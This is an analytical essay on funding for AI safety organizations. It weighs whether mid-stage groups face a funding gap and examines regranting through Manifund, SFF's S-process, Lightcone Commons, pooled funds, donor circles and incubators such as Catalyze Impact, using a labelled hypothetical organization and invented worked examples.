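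The remark is fairly credible because Favaloro admitted the foundation's failing in the same reply. However, he wrote it before the foundation had openly asked for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* then offered about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough, for anything from computing credits to a new organization. The technical team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, and one of its members saw no obvious fall in quality as it grew. Many people with good projects had probably been waiting to be asked. Favaloro also wanted projects that were ready, a condition that is harder to meet for a researcher with an idea than for an existing team like Marram, the hypothetical group that tests AI models.

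If weak work explains the failures, size shouldn't matter among applicants whom evaluators rate equally, and more money shouldn't help the groups that funders refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published something close to a test of the second prediction. SFF recommended $34.3 million in grants in its 2025 round, and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates how the same evaluators would have spent another $15 million. Only four of the 55 recipients on that list had received nothing in the real round. By that estimate, SFF would have refused nearly all the same applicants even with 44% more money. Benjamin Todd, who evaluated applications for SFF in 2024, warned that evaluators had put less thought into a similar list that year, but the result still favors the quality explanation.

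Evaluators don't agree on which organizations are good, though. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had three groups of evaluators with separate budgets. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 awards, and one group fully funded 30 of them. Those 30 include 26 of the 44 awards below $250,000 but only four of the 44 larger ones. This is partly arithmetic, since each award is the sum of what the groups gave. But it also suggests that an organization that needs $500,000 usually has to convince more people than a small project, which can get by with one enthusiastic group.

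A refusal is also poor evidence of what a funder thought of a proposal. Hazell found it especially hard to say no when the reason was a lack of time rather than the proposal's quality. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a grants programme that funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander told the unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, which he had turned down because he couldn't investigate them deeply enough, had a conflict of interest or didn't have the money.

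Grantmakers with enough time can still misjudge a proposal. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing lead doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thought full-time grantmakers spent too little time building organizations or doing technical work, and so found it hard to back promising ideas that other people overlooked. If he is right, funders underrate some of the groups they consider weak.

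### A shortage among the smallest projects

Todd argued in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy was so large and so short of staff that it could easily miss grants to individuals, anything urgent, and new organizations needing less than $250,000. If so, mid-stage organizations would be better off than earlier-stage projects.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, gives figures that support Todd. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, SFF's was $100,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) was $25,000. Open Philanthropy also spent about 14 times as much on AI safety each year as the LTFF. There are three main arguments that small projects faced a shortage. First, the funds that served them had the least money and the most applications to judge per dollar granted. Second, individuals were less well known than organizations, so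 funders found them harder to assess. Third, demand could rise quickly, because a researcher can apply for a grant without first taking the time to build an organization. The main counterargument is that small grants are less risky.

By the same figures, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety at an average of $1.67 million per grant, which works out to about 200 grants. Half of those, about 100, were below $257,000. By comparison, the LTFF made 263 grants in a single year. Open Philanthropy sometimes funded small projects, such as a $130,000 test at ETH Zürich of whether AI agents can devise attacks on other systems, but most small projects clearly got their money elsewhere.

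These observations all predate the funding of 2026, as does the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) claim in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that it was sometimes the only place where technical researchers applied. When the LTFF announced its closure, it said that other funders had since set up large programmes of small grants for technical work, policy, fieldbuilding and career changes. BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants are an example. But the LTFF has closed, and Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

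Some people still argued in 2026 that small projects had trouble getting money from established funders. The founders of grantmaking.ai, a public database of funding opportunities, wrote that these funders were best suited to large grants, past grantees and people they already knew. The founders also described many smaller projects that didn't fit those categories, some of which might need only $30,000 to survive another quarter. EA Funds said in August that many institutional funders didn't make grants as small as $25,000. Both groups were raising money for small grants at the time.

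A shortage of this kind predicts that the chance of getting funded rises steadily with size, so that a lone researcher does worst, Marram does better and an institute does best. The mid-stage gap predicts that Marram does worse than both the researcher and the institute. Testing which is right requires success rates for good applicants at each size, and only the smallest projects have a usable figure. In grantmaking.ai's first round, 33 of the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed received money, or 36%. If 60% of the endorsed groups asking for $500,000 typically got it, the mid-stage claim would look wrong, even if those groups found raising the money hard, whereas a rate of 15% would make the claim look right. A severe shortage at the bottom could also hide one in the middle, because fewer projects would get far enough to need mid-stage funding.

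### Subjects that struggle at every size

Todd also listed kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient, confirms that grantmakers sometimes can't fund work they think is good because the donors they work for have firm preferences against it. Hazell rarely ran into this at Coefficient, but knew others who had found it a much bigger problem.

If subject matter causes the shortfalls, large organizations in fields that funders avoid should run short too, and some did. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does research and has a separate political arm, received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, according to the *Overview*. By late 2024 Open Philanthropy was no longer funding it, according to Todd, who thought that CAIS and its political arm could both use more than the $2.7 million SFF had just given them. Lightcone, which runs the forum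 LessWrong and a conference center, faced what Todd called a major shortfall. Neither was a small team just past its first grant. Todd didn't explain why Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CAIS, so the reason may not have been its subject matter.

A funder may also reject an organization because of its subject and quality together. When Open Philanthropy refused the Center for AI Policy, it told the group that it had an "especially high bar" for lobbying organizations and that it doubted the group's political skills. A funder might accept a weakness in a laboratory that it would not accept in a lobbying group. Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy, however. It gave $580,236 over two years to Good Ancestors, which advocates policies in Australia to reduce catastrophic risks. That is about $290,000 a year, near the bottom of the mid-stage range.

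This explanation predicts that two groups in the same field will do about equally well whatever their size, but that two groups of the same size may do differently if their fields differ. Testing this requires defining fields fairly narrowly. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* concluded that most of Open Philanthropy's technical money went to "meta" work and very little to making systems safe directly. The classification relied mostly on the names of grants and contains errors. Still, a small alignment group and a large evaluation group could both count as technical but have very different odds of getting funded, and someone comparing them might wrongly attribute the difference to size.

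### Hiring ahead of the money

Apart Research and the Center for AI Policy both expanded before securing the income to pay for it. Marram's invented finances show how much damage that can do. With $480,000 in the bank and costs of $80,000 a month, Marram can wait four months for a funder's answer and still have the two months of funds it needs to close properly.

Suppose Marram's director is confident of a large grant and adds four people to the staff of eight, at the same cost per person. Marram now spends $120,000 a month, and closing would cost $240,000. It can wait only two months, half as long as before, so a funder that takes three months to decide will be too late.

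Funding trends are a bad guide to how many people an organization can afford to employ. The *Overview* estimates that the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals also fluctuated because it counted multi-year grants entirely in the year it made them, including an $11 million, five-year grant to one university center in 2021. A director who projected future funding from those totals could easily have hired more staff than the organization could afford.

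If premature hiring causes the shortfalls, organizations should get into trouble by growing too fast, so a mid-sized group that stays the same size should be safe. ALTER, which has a stable basic budget, fits that prediction, but Arkose closed after asking only for enough to continue its existing work.

Early hiring is not always a mistake, because funders like to see results and a group may need the extra staff to produce them. Resolution and FAR.AI waited to hire until funders had committed the money, but few mid-stage organizations can do that. Funders' reluctance may therefore be one reason these groups risk hiring early. Doing so shortens the time a group can wait for new funding, but whether it runs short also depends on how long funders take.

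### A test

A proper test for a mid-stage gap would include everyone who applied to several funders in the same year, including rejected applicants. For each applicant, researchers would record the amount requested, the annual budget, the field, how fast the staff had grown, and the rating evaluators gave before they knew how much money was available. They would then compare applicants in the same field with similar ratings. If there is a mid-stage gap, applicants with budgets of $250,000 to $3 million should be rejected more often and wait longer for funding than smaller and larger ones, even among groups that hadn't grown quickly.

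The LTFF has some of this information. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those with an average above a threshold, which was between 2 and 2.5 for most of its history and later rose to 2.9. Someone with access to its records could check whether larger organizations did worse among applications that scored about 3. But the LTFF had little money and might have refused a good $400,000 request for that reason alone, so the test would also need a large funder's records.

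The public can at least sort grants by size. The table below groups SFF's 2025 awards into ranges, with the top of each full range twice the bottom. Keeping that ratio the same avoids the mistake that created a false "missing middle" in tables of company sizes.

| Size of award | Number of awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $62,500 | 8 | $0.3 million |
| $62,500–$125,000 | 17 | $1.5 million |
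| $125,000–$250,000 | 19 | $3.4 million |
| $250,000–$500,000 | 19 | $6.3 million |
| $500,000–$1 million | 17 | $11.6 million |
| $1 million–$2 million | 7 | $9.2 million |
| Over $2 million | 1 | $2.0 million |

SFF made about as many awards between $250,000 and $1 million as between $62,500 and $250,000, so there is no dip in the larger range. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the money went to AI. A quarter of it was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, so some awards may be smaller than they look.

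Open Philanthropy's older grants show no obvious dip either. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* reports a statistical test suggesting that their sizes could well follow a lognormal distribution, which has a single peak on a logarithmic scale. Given the median and average in the *Overview*, that peak would be at $257,000, and about 40% of grants would be between $250,000 and $3 million. This is weak evidence, since grant sizes could pass the test even if mid-sized grants were somewhat scarce.

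SFF's list of further funding gives little sign that its evaluators thought mid-sized groups were shorter of money than small ones. If they had, they should have given mid-sized groups more of the extra $15 million. Excluding two biosecurity projects, recipients of less than $250,000 would have had roughly 41% added to their awards, those with $250,000 to $1 million about 50%, and those with more than $1 million only 12%. But about $1.8 million of the middle group's gain would have gone to FAR.AI and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and both were already well past the mid-stage. Without them, the middle group's figure is 43%, almost the same as for the smaller awards. SFF also left minor additions off the list, so the smaller recipients' figure could be as high as 56%.

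METR's $548,000 award shows why a grant's size is not a reliable measure of the organization's size. Recipients' budgets are hard to find because more than a third of SFF's 2025 awards went through another organization, such as a fiscal sponsor, whose accounts may cover many projects.

Published rejection rates are no more helpful. The British government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project and funded 60, according to UK AISI. That is at most 7.5%, close to the rates for Alexander's programme and grantmaking.ai, while the LTFF funded 30% of applicants in the year to March 2023. None of these figures separates small applicants from larger ones, and they all depend on the stage at which counting starts. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, so about one in eight applications reached the shortlist and about three in five of those were funded.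 The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* promises a full evaluation only to "guaranteed eligible" applications, so a rate based on those would leave out people who failed earlier. The largest funder usually finds its grantees through its own research, according to Manifund, so a group it never notices isn't counted as rejected.

Nobody publishes enough dates to compare waiting times. SFF announces its main results to applicants of every size on the same day. The closest available comparison is between Timaeus, which took 17 months to get from its first grant to one above $1 million, and Apart, which had not received one that large after two and a half years.

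### Few applicants or few willing funders

Even a clear dip in the number of mid-sized grants wouldn't prove that funders avoid them. The number of grants depends on how many groups apply as well as on how many of those get money. In this invented example, both cases produce the same list of grants:

| Size of request | Applicants if few apply | Share funded | Applicants if funders are unwilling | Share funded | Grants in either case |
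|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 30% | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Middle | 20 | 50% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Large | 30 | 60% | 30 | 60% | 18 |

If few mid-sized organizations apply, each has a better chance than a small applicant, and the field mainly needs more organizations. But if funders are unwilling to support mid-sized organizations, 90 of the 100 that apply get nothing. SFF's table has a similar limit, because it shows 36 awards between $250,000 and $1 million but not how many groups needed that much. There might have been 60 or 300.

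There are reasons to think few groups apply. EA Funds argues that the field lacks organizations. The field has many courses and fellowships for training individuals but much less support for starting organizations, and a potential founder must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. Since most organizations start small, a shortage of new ones today would mean few mid-sized applicants in two or three years.

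Unwilling funders can also cause a shortage of applicants. A founder who has watched similar groups fail to raise $500,000 may ask for $150,000 instead, or close the project and join an AI company. Funders' records would then list the founder as a small applicant or not at all. To find these founders, someone would have to ask seed grantees who never applied for a larger grant why they didn't.

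## Regranting and pooled funds

Donors can support mid-stage organizations without building a foundation. They can give a trusted individual a budget to distribute (regranting) or share the work of choosing grantees with other donors through a pooled fund. Either approach could ease the problems that might cause a mid-stage gap: grantmakers' limited time, small funders' low limits, slow answers, and funders copying one another.

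### How a regrant is made

Manifund's money comes from donors, who can support its regranting programme as a whole, back a particular regrantor or suggest one of their own. Manifund asks them to put 5% towards its running costs. It looks for regrantors with good judgment, enough time and a steady supply of promising projects. Some are well known in AI safety, while others have few connections but seemed promising. Manifund thinks many of the best have been employees of AI companies.

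A project can post a public proposal on Manifund, or a regrantor can approach it. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. The regrantor decides alone and often publishes a few sentences of explanation, and Manifund handles the paperwork and payment. Projects don't have to wait for a grant round, so the money can come in time for an emergency. Apart Research expected to run out of money in June 2025, and the regrantor Richard Ngo gave it $100,000 that month.

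Regrantors have had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors to start with $100,000 each. If it reached its $5 million target, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Those budgets total $4 million, which would leave money to top up the budgets of regrantors who chose well. Manifund also planned to ask employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting, now that more of them can sell their shares.

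Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 regrants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, or an average of about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project. Most grants are smaller than average. Of the 146 made between April 2025 and June 2026, half were for $5,000 or less, and some of those only paid for a researcher to attend a conference. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about two-fifths of the money.

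### A start or a whole year

In that period, only Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received as much from regrantors as the smallest mid-stage budget. It got $365,000 from five regrantors. The next largest totals were $150,000 for Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, and $135,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

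Apart came fourth with $115,000. Its emergency appeal page on Manifund shows $135,000 raised, including money from other donors. This was 14% of the $954,800 it wanted, and only slightly more than the $120,000 it had said would keep its software work going after it cut staff and programmes. The regrantors responded in time, but they didn't have enough money to save the whole team.

Marram, the hypothetical group that tests AI models, needs $960,000 a year, nearly half of what all Manifund's regrantors gave in the 2025 programme. Funding it for a year would take the entire starting budgets of ten regrantors with $100,000 each, or five with $200,000 each. Regrants can cover a year of a mid-stage organization's costs only near the bottom of the range, and only if several regrantors agree. They are better suited to keeping an organization open while it waits for a larger funder. Lyptus received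 $150,000 in bridge funding from one regrantor, Joel Becker, and the same sum would keep Marram running for almost two months.

Richardson, who works at Manifund, looked for early-stage projects that needed money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and cases where a regrantor knew something that donors didn't. A group with eight staff and a public record doesn't fit most of these criteria well, and the programme isn't really meant to fund a group for a whole year. Manifund was less excited about its own $335,000 of regrants to Apollo than about some others because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

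Richardson, whose review gives low-confidence opinions, also has reservations about one of the grants it praises. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly provided $9,000, Open Philanthropy noticed the proposal and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. Leech therefore received more than the highest amount requested, and the spare money went to the next edition. The updated survey was published, but it got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared. Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been especially good.

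Manifund judges the programme as a whole by treating each regrant like a share whose value rises when the organization raises more money. On that basis, its $143,000 for Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the programme had cost. This mostly measures how well regrantors predict what large funders will like. A regrant to a good organization that no large funder ever supports would count as a loss, although such an organization may need regrants most.

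Regranting reduces the work of evaluating applicants, because a regrantor often knows them already. Manifund argues that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". This is plausible for someone who has spent years in a narrow field and knows two or three people who need money, though the advantage should shrink as the budget grows.

Regrantors also back work that larger funders avoid. Two of those who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure said it had trouble raising money from the usual funders. Leech, also a regrantor, compared Apart with four other groups that bring newcomers into AI safety and noted that three of them struggled to get money from institutions too. But regrantors can also follow each other. In March 2026, four of them each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which works on public oversight of AI. They may have reached the same view independently,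 but each could see what the others had written.

### How the S-process divides $1 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has its evaluators consider the same applicants together. In its S-process, short for "simulation process", each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The evaluators then take turns in software, and each turn's money goes to the applicant that evaluator values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

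In this invented example, Ada and Ben control $500,000 each. The applicants are Marram, a new project that needs only $100,000, and a large institute. Ada and Ben score the value of each successive $100,000:

| Evaluator and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: Marram | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ada: new project | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada: institute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
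| Ben: Marram | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: new project | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: institute | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ada goes first and gives $100,000 to Marram. Ben gives $100,000 to the new project. Over the next four turns, Ada gives Marram another $200,000 and Ben gives the institute $200,000. On Ada's fourth turn, the next $100,000 for Marram is worth 4 to her and the next $100,000 for the institute is worth 5, so she gives to the institute. Ben also gives $100,000 to the institute. Ada then gives another $100,000 to Marram, and Ben gives the last $100,000 to the institute. Marram ends up with $400,000, the new project with $100,000 and the institute with $500,000.

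The real software moves money in much smaller steps, but the principle is the same. Ada would have paid for the new project if Ben hadn't, and neither had to wait to see what the other would do. Ben's low opinion of Marram didn't stop Ada from funding it. This makes the process a fairly good remedy for copying, provided the evaluators form their own opinions before discussing them.

It does less for an organization that needs a large sum. Marram was Ada's favorite, yet it got only enough money for five months. Even if she had scored every dollar of its budget at 8, she could have given it only the $500,000 she controlled, leaving it $460,000 short unless Ben changed his mind. In SFF's 2025 round, too, the larger awards usually needed support from more than one group of evaluators.

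The method also suits organizations that can make good use of each extra dollar. Suppose a training programme can't open with less than $600,000. The first $500,000 is worth very little without the rest, and an evaluator who enters that low value may never reach the dollars that would let the programme open. The evaluator could instead spread the value evenly over the whole sum, but the money might run out at $400,000 and leave the programme with a grant it can't use.

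### Speculation Grants and matching pledges

Speculation Grants let the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) send money before a round finishes. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the "speculators" who approve these grants, and SFF returns money to their budgets when it settles the grants in a later round.

Speculation Grants also influence which applications are fully evaluated. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add an applicant without one, but rarely do. This filter saves evaluators time, though they still had over 200 applications to consider in 2026. However, an unfamiliar group must first interest one of about 40 speculators and then convince the evaluators. Speculation Grants help with timing and the burden of evaluation, but they are too small to solve the problem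 of low limits.

SFF makes matching pledges to bring in other donors. It promises to add to outside donations at an agreed rate, up to a maximum. If it pledged Marram $300,000 at $2 for every outside dollar, Marram would need to raise $150,000 from others to collect all of it. If Marram raised only $50,000, SFF would give it $100,000. A pledge is attractive if Marram already has donors who might give more. If it has none, a pledge is worth much less than a grant of the same size, and it adds another decision to wait for.

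Matching pledges may not bring in as much new money as they appear to. A past SFF applicant, commenting on the launch of Lightcone Commons, wrote that much matching doesn't really cause extra donations. They added that it would be odd for Dustin Moskovitz's money, given through Coefficient Giving, to unlock more of his money from another fund. Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special treatment and lets evaluators decide whether a pledge makes a grant more worthwhile.

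### What Lightcone Commons changes

Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the software that SFF uses. In 2026 they opened Lightcone Commons, which offers a version of it to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Funders see the applications before promising anything and can withdraw until the end of the round. They can fund projects directly or rank the evaluators they trust, the same way evaluators rank projects.

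When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one funder with $10 million and another with $5 million both want Marram to receive at least $600,000, the first pays $400,000 and the second pays $200,000. If only the first thinks Marram should have its full $960,000, it pays the remaining $360,000 alone.

This addresses what Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme, called "donor-chicken", in which donors delay because they hope somebody else will pay first. A funder could still pretend to be less interested than it is so that others pay instead. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its evaluators, admits that people can game the process a little, but thinks the others would notice. Once every funder approves the final list, each has two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars any that don't from future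 rounds.

Sharing evaluations saves funders a lot of time. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator needs only two or three hours for a round. Choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes around 10 hours, and choosing projects directly takes around 50. If 20 funders each spent 10 hours instead of 50, they would save 800 hours in total. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours for each later round, but all the funders can use their work.

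Unlike SFF's evaluators, they can ignore applications outside their subjects. They should therefore read the others more closely, although nobody might choose to assess an organization doing unusual work. Staff read every application first and give it a star rating. One commenter asked whether those ratings would steer the money towards the staff's own preferences.

Applicants also save time. They answer four questions, can edit their answers later, and don't have to reapply if they miss a deadline. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Donors can attach funds for particular subjects, such as the Epistemics Fund sponsored by the research organization Ought. An application to that fund also enters the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Marram could therefore reach many funders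 without spending 20 hours on each.

Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, whereas SFF held one main round in 2026. More frequent rounds help, but the first timetable could still have been too slow for Marram. An organization that missed the August 23 deadline could expect an answer around January 23 and the money up to a month later, a wait that could use up Marram's six-month runway. Habryka told a critic that after the first round, waits would average closer to two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks.

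For urgent cases, a funder can give individuals a budget for immediate grants. Suppose one of these individuals gives Marram $80,000, enough for a month, and the next round awards it $400,000. The first $80,000 of that award refills the individual's budget, and Marram receives the other $320,000. This lets individuals take a risk on an organization that can't wait, but it also gives them a reason to prefer applicants they expect the evaluators to like. Lightcone Commons tries to limit this by encouraging funders to refill part of the budget when an organization narrowly misses an award in the round.

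The service charges funders 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to evaluators, though large funders pay less. At the full rate, funders would pay an extra $48,000 on Marram's $960,000. That fee seems reasonable if the service replaces several separate investigations.

A harder problem is that several evaluators lead organizations that need grants. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yafah Edelman is a senior manager at Epoch AI, and Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a request for $650,000 from Balsa Research, a policy group that Mowshowitz helps with advice and fundraising. People in these positions probably know the field unusually well, but they also have friends and competitors among the applicants. Funders worried about this can follow other evaluators, but no funder or evaluator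 can veto someone else's grant.

Habryka initially expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. By November, Manifund put the figure at about $45 million. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* has since announced that the grants are decided. The $275,000 award to Manifold Markets would pay for about three and a half months of Marram's work. How much the round helped mid-stage organizations depends on how many of them got most of the money they needed. Giving ten similar-sized groups a quarter of their budgets would cost about as much as fully funding two or three, but would leave each group in a much weaker position.

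### Pools with a single decision-maker

Some pooled funds leave the decision to a single team. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which supports urgent work, can afford mid-sized grants that regrantors can't. Manifund expected AISTOF to give $40 million in 2026, and Marram's annual budget would be only 2.4% of that. Neuronpedia, whose tools help researchers see how AI models work internally, received its first funding in July 2023, a $2,500 regrant from Manifund. Larger funders later supported it, including AISTOF, SFF and the LTFF.

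According to UK AISI, AISTOF also contributes to the Alignment Project, the British government's pool for research grants. Money can therefore pass through two pooled funds before it reaches a researcher. This saves the original donors almost all the evaluation work but leaves them little influence over who gets the money.

Longview Philanthropy raised $1.5 million for its Emerging Challenges Fund from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. Longview's staff could respond to urgent opportunities within days, faster than the donors could have by deciding together. The full $1.5 million would have supported Marram for only about 19 months. Longview is now closing the fund. Longview's Frontier AI Fund pools donors' money specifically for AI work.

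A pooled fund lets one team evaluate an organization on behalf of many donors and make a larger grant than any of them could alone. If the team declines, the applicant in effect loses all of those donors at once, because they have already handed over the decision. When separate funders copy a refusal, by contrast, the applicant might still persuade one of them to reconsider.

A pool run by a publicly supported charity can also help American grantees pass the public support test, as long as donors haven't earmarked the money for them.

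Pooled funds also depend on the organizations that run them. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the Meridian Institute, which first managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. A grantee can lose its usual contact this way even if no donor has lost interest.

### Donor circles

In a donor circle, members compare applicants and share the work of investigating them, but each decides where to give their own money. Eight members giving $120,000 each could fund Marram for a year. This helps when each donor can give only a limited amount, and it gives each member's opinion some weight. Ambitious Impact aimed its funding circles at charities in their middle years for much the same reason.

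A circle saves less time if every member insists on a separate investigation. If they all defer to the member who did the work, it saves a lot, but then one person's mistake can lose the applicant all eight grants. The slowest member may also hold up the last part of the budget.

Foundations can cooperate in a similar way. In their joint 2026 call, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic let applicants use one form to approach both foundations, which are normally hard to reach. Astralis expected the first application to take less than an hour and promised an initial response within four weeks.

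### Sharing applications with everyone

Any donor can use grantmaking.ai's public database to find projects to fund. Grantmaking.ai's first round was clearly meant for new projects. It had a limit of $50,000 per project, and its 33 grants averaged about $30,000, enough to cover Marram's costs for 11 days.

The database may be more useful to larger organizations than the grants are. Reviewers had endorsed 58 projects that received no funding, and another funder could start from their opinions. Lightcone Commons already imports grantmaking.ai's applications. Open Philanthropy similarly gave $5,000 to Leech's survey of AI safety research after the proposal appeared in public.

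Publishing applications could also encourage donors to copy each other's decisions. If a project has been in the database for months without a grant, a donor may assume that others know of a problem, when they may only have run out of time or money. Reviewers could reduce this risk by recording why a project went unfunded. A database also can't make donors decide faster or give more.

### The same money in different pools

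An organization with grants from four pooled funds may depend on far fewer than four donors. The known backers of the main pools overlap:

| Pool | Known sources of money |
|---|---|
| SFF, 2026 main round as announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons, planned first round | Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF, AI Risk Mitigation Fund, two anonymous donors, two smaller donors |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn, two other foundations |
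| Alignment Project | British government, AISTOF, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others |

When Lightcone Commons opened, Tallinn planned to give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, together about 62% of the roughly $24 million from all its funders. Tallinn's contribution depended on $10 million from others, which encouraged new donors to join but meant the round could lose his money too if too few did. Caleb Parikh led both the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which each planned to add about $2 million.

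The overlap affects how secure the funding is more than it affects which organizations get grants. Different evaluators can reach different conclusions about how to spend Tallinn's money, so an organization that SFF rejects may still get funding from Lightcone Commons. But if Tallinn stopped giving to AI safety, both would lose one of their largest donors.

New donors may soon join. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These donations would make the pools less dependent on two people, but the pools would still depend on the price of AI companies' shares. Chen asked several people who know the field how likely those companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them reported that Claude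 had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. In such a crash, an organization supported by SFF, Lightcone Commons and a regrantor who works at Anthropic could lose all three sources of funding in the same year.

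## Incubators, fiscal sponsors and shared operations

Incubators, fiscal sponsors and shared offices spread the cost of starting and running an organization over several grantees, much as pooled funds spread the cost of choosing grantees over several donors. Only incubators regularly bring in money, and only if they have seed money of their own or donors ready to meet the founders. A fiscal sponsor lets a project take grants it couldn't otherwise accept, but a funder still has to decide to make them. Shared offices and hired bookkeepers mostly just lower costs.

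### What an incubator does

An incubator picks people who might start organizations, sometimes before they have a partner or a firm plan, and works with them for a few months. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator for AI safety, was founded on the belief that the field has too few organizations. It modeled its programme on Charity Entrepreneurship's.

Catalyze wanted to bring together at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs. Participants worked with possible co-founders to see whether they got along, and could request a stipend during this time. Mentors advised participants on their plans, and participants met possible funders towards the end. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes a circle of donors who consider three to six proposals in each round, for roughly $50,000 to $300,000 each. Members can choose for themselves or leave the decision to independent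 regrantors.

The first London programme ran in the winter of 2024–25 and produced eleven organizations. The table shows the sums they told Catalyze Impact they wanted at the end of the programme. A dash means that neither Catalyze nor the organization's later announcements provide the information.

| Organization | Work | Legal form in early 2025 | Sum sought | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
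| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards against AI models that try to evade them | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 | — |
| Vectis AI (unnamed at the time) | AI agents for safety research | Company | $400,000 | Merged with Lyra as Coordinal |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 | Coordinal raised $125,000, dormant since 2026 |
| TamperSec | Tamper-detecting boxes for AI hardware | Company | $1.5 million–$2 million | Later advertised three jobs |
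| Netholabs | Recording and emulating brains | Company | — | — |
| More Light | Protecting insiders who speak up about AI companies | Nonprofit | About $700,000 | — |
| Luthien | Oversight tools for AI models in use | — | $500,000 | Became a company in 2026 |
| Live Theory | New research methods | Nonprofit | $100,000–$500,000 | — |
| Anchor Research | How AI agents behave over days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–$200,000 | — |
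| Aintelope | Alignment methods based on biology | — | $475,000 | — |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company employees | — | — | — |

Six of the nine organizations that named a sum wanted at least $400,000, so most of this class needed a mid-stage budget before finishing the seed stage. Excluding the two companies, the groups that gave figures wanted $2.3 million to $2.9 million in total. The largest round the seed network describes would total $1.8 million, in six grants of $300,000.

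By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, and most had raised six or seven figures, according to Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a copy of Catalyze's own page. Those figures could mean eight groups with $100,000 each or eight with several million. Catalyze's Manifund proposal, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, had set a harder target, that at least 30% of the organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. For a class of eleven, that means four organizations, but only TamperSec said it wanted that much, so the class was never likely to meet the target.

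### One class member's attempt to grow

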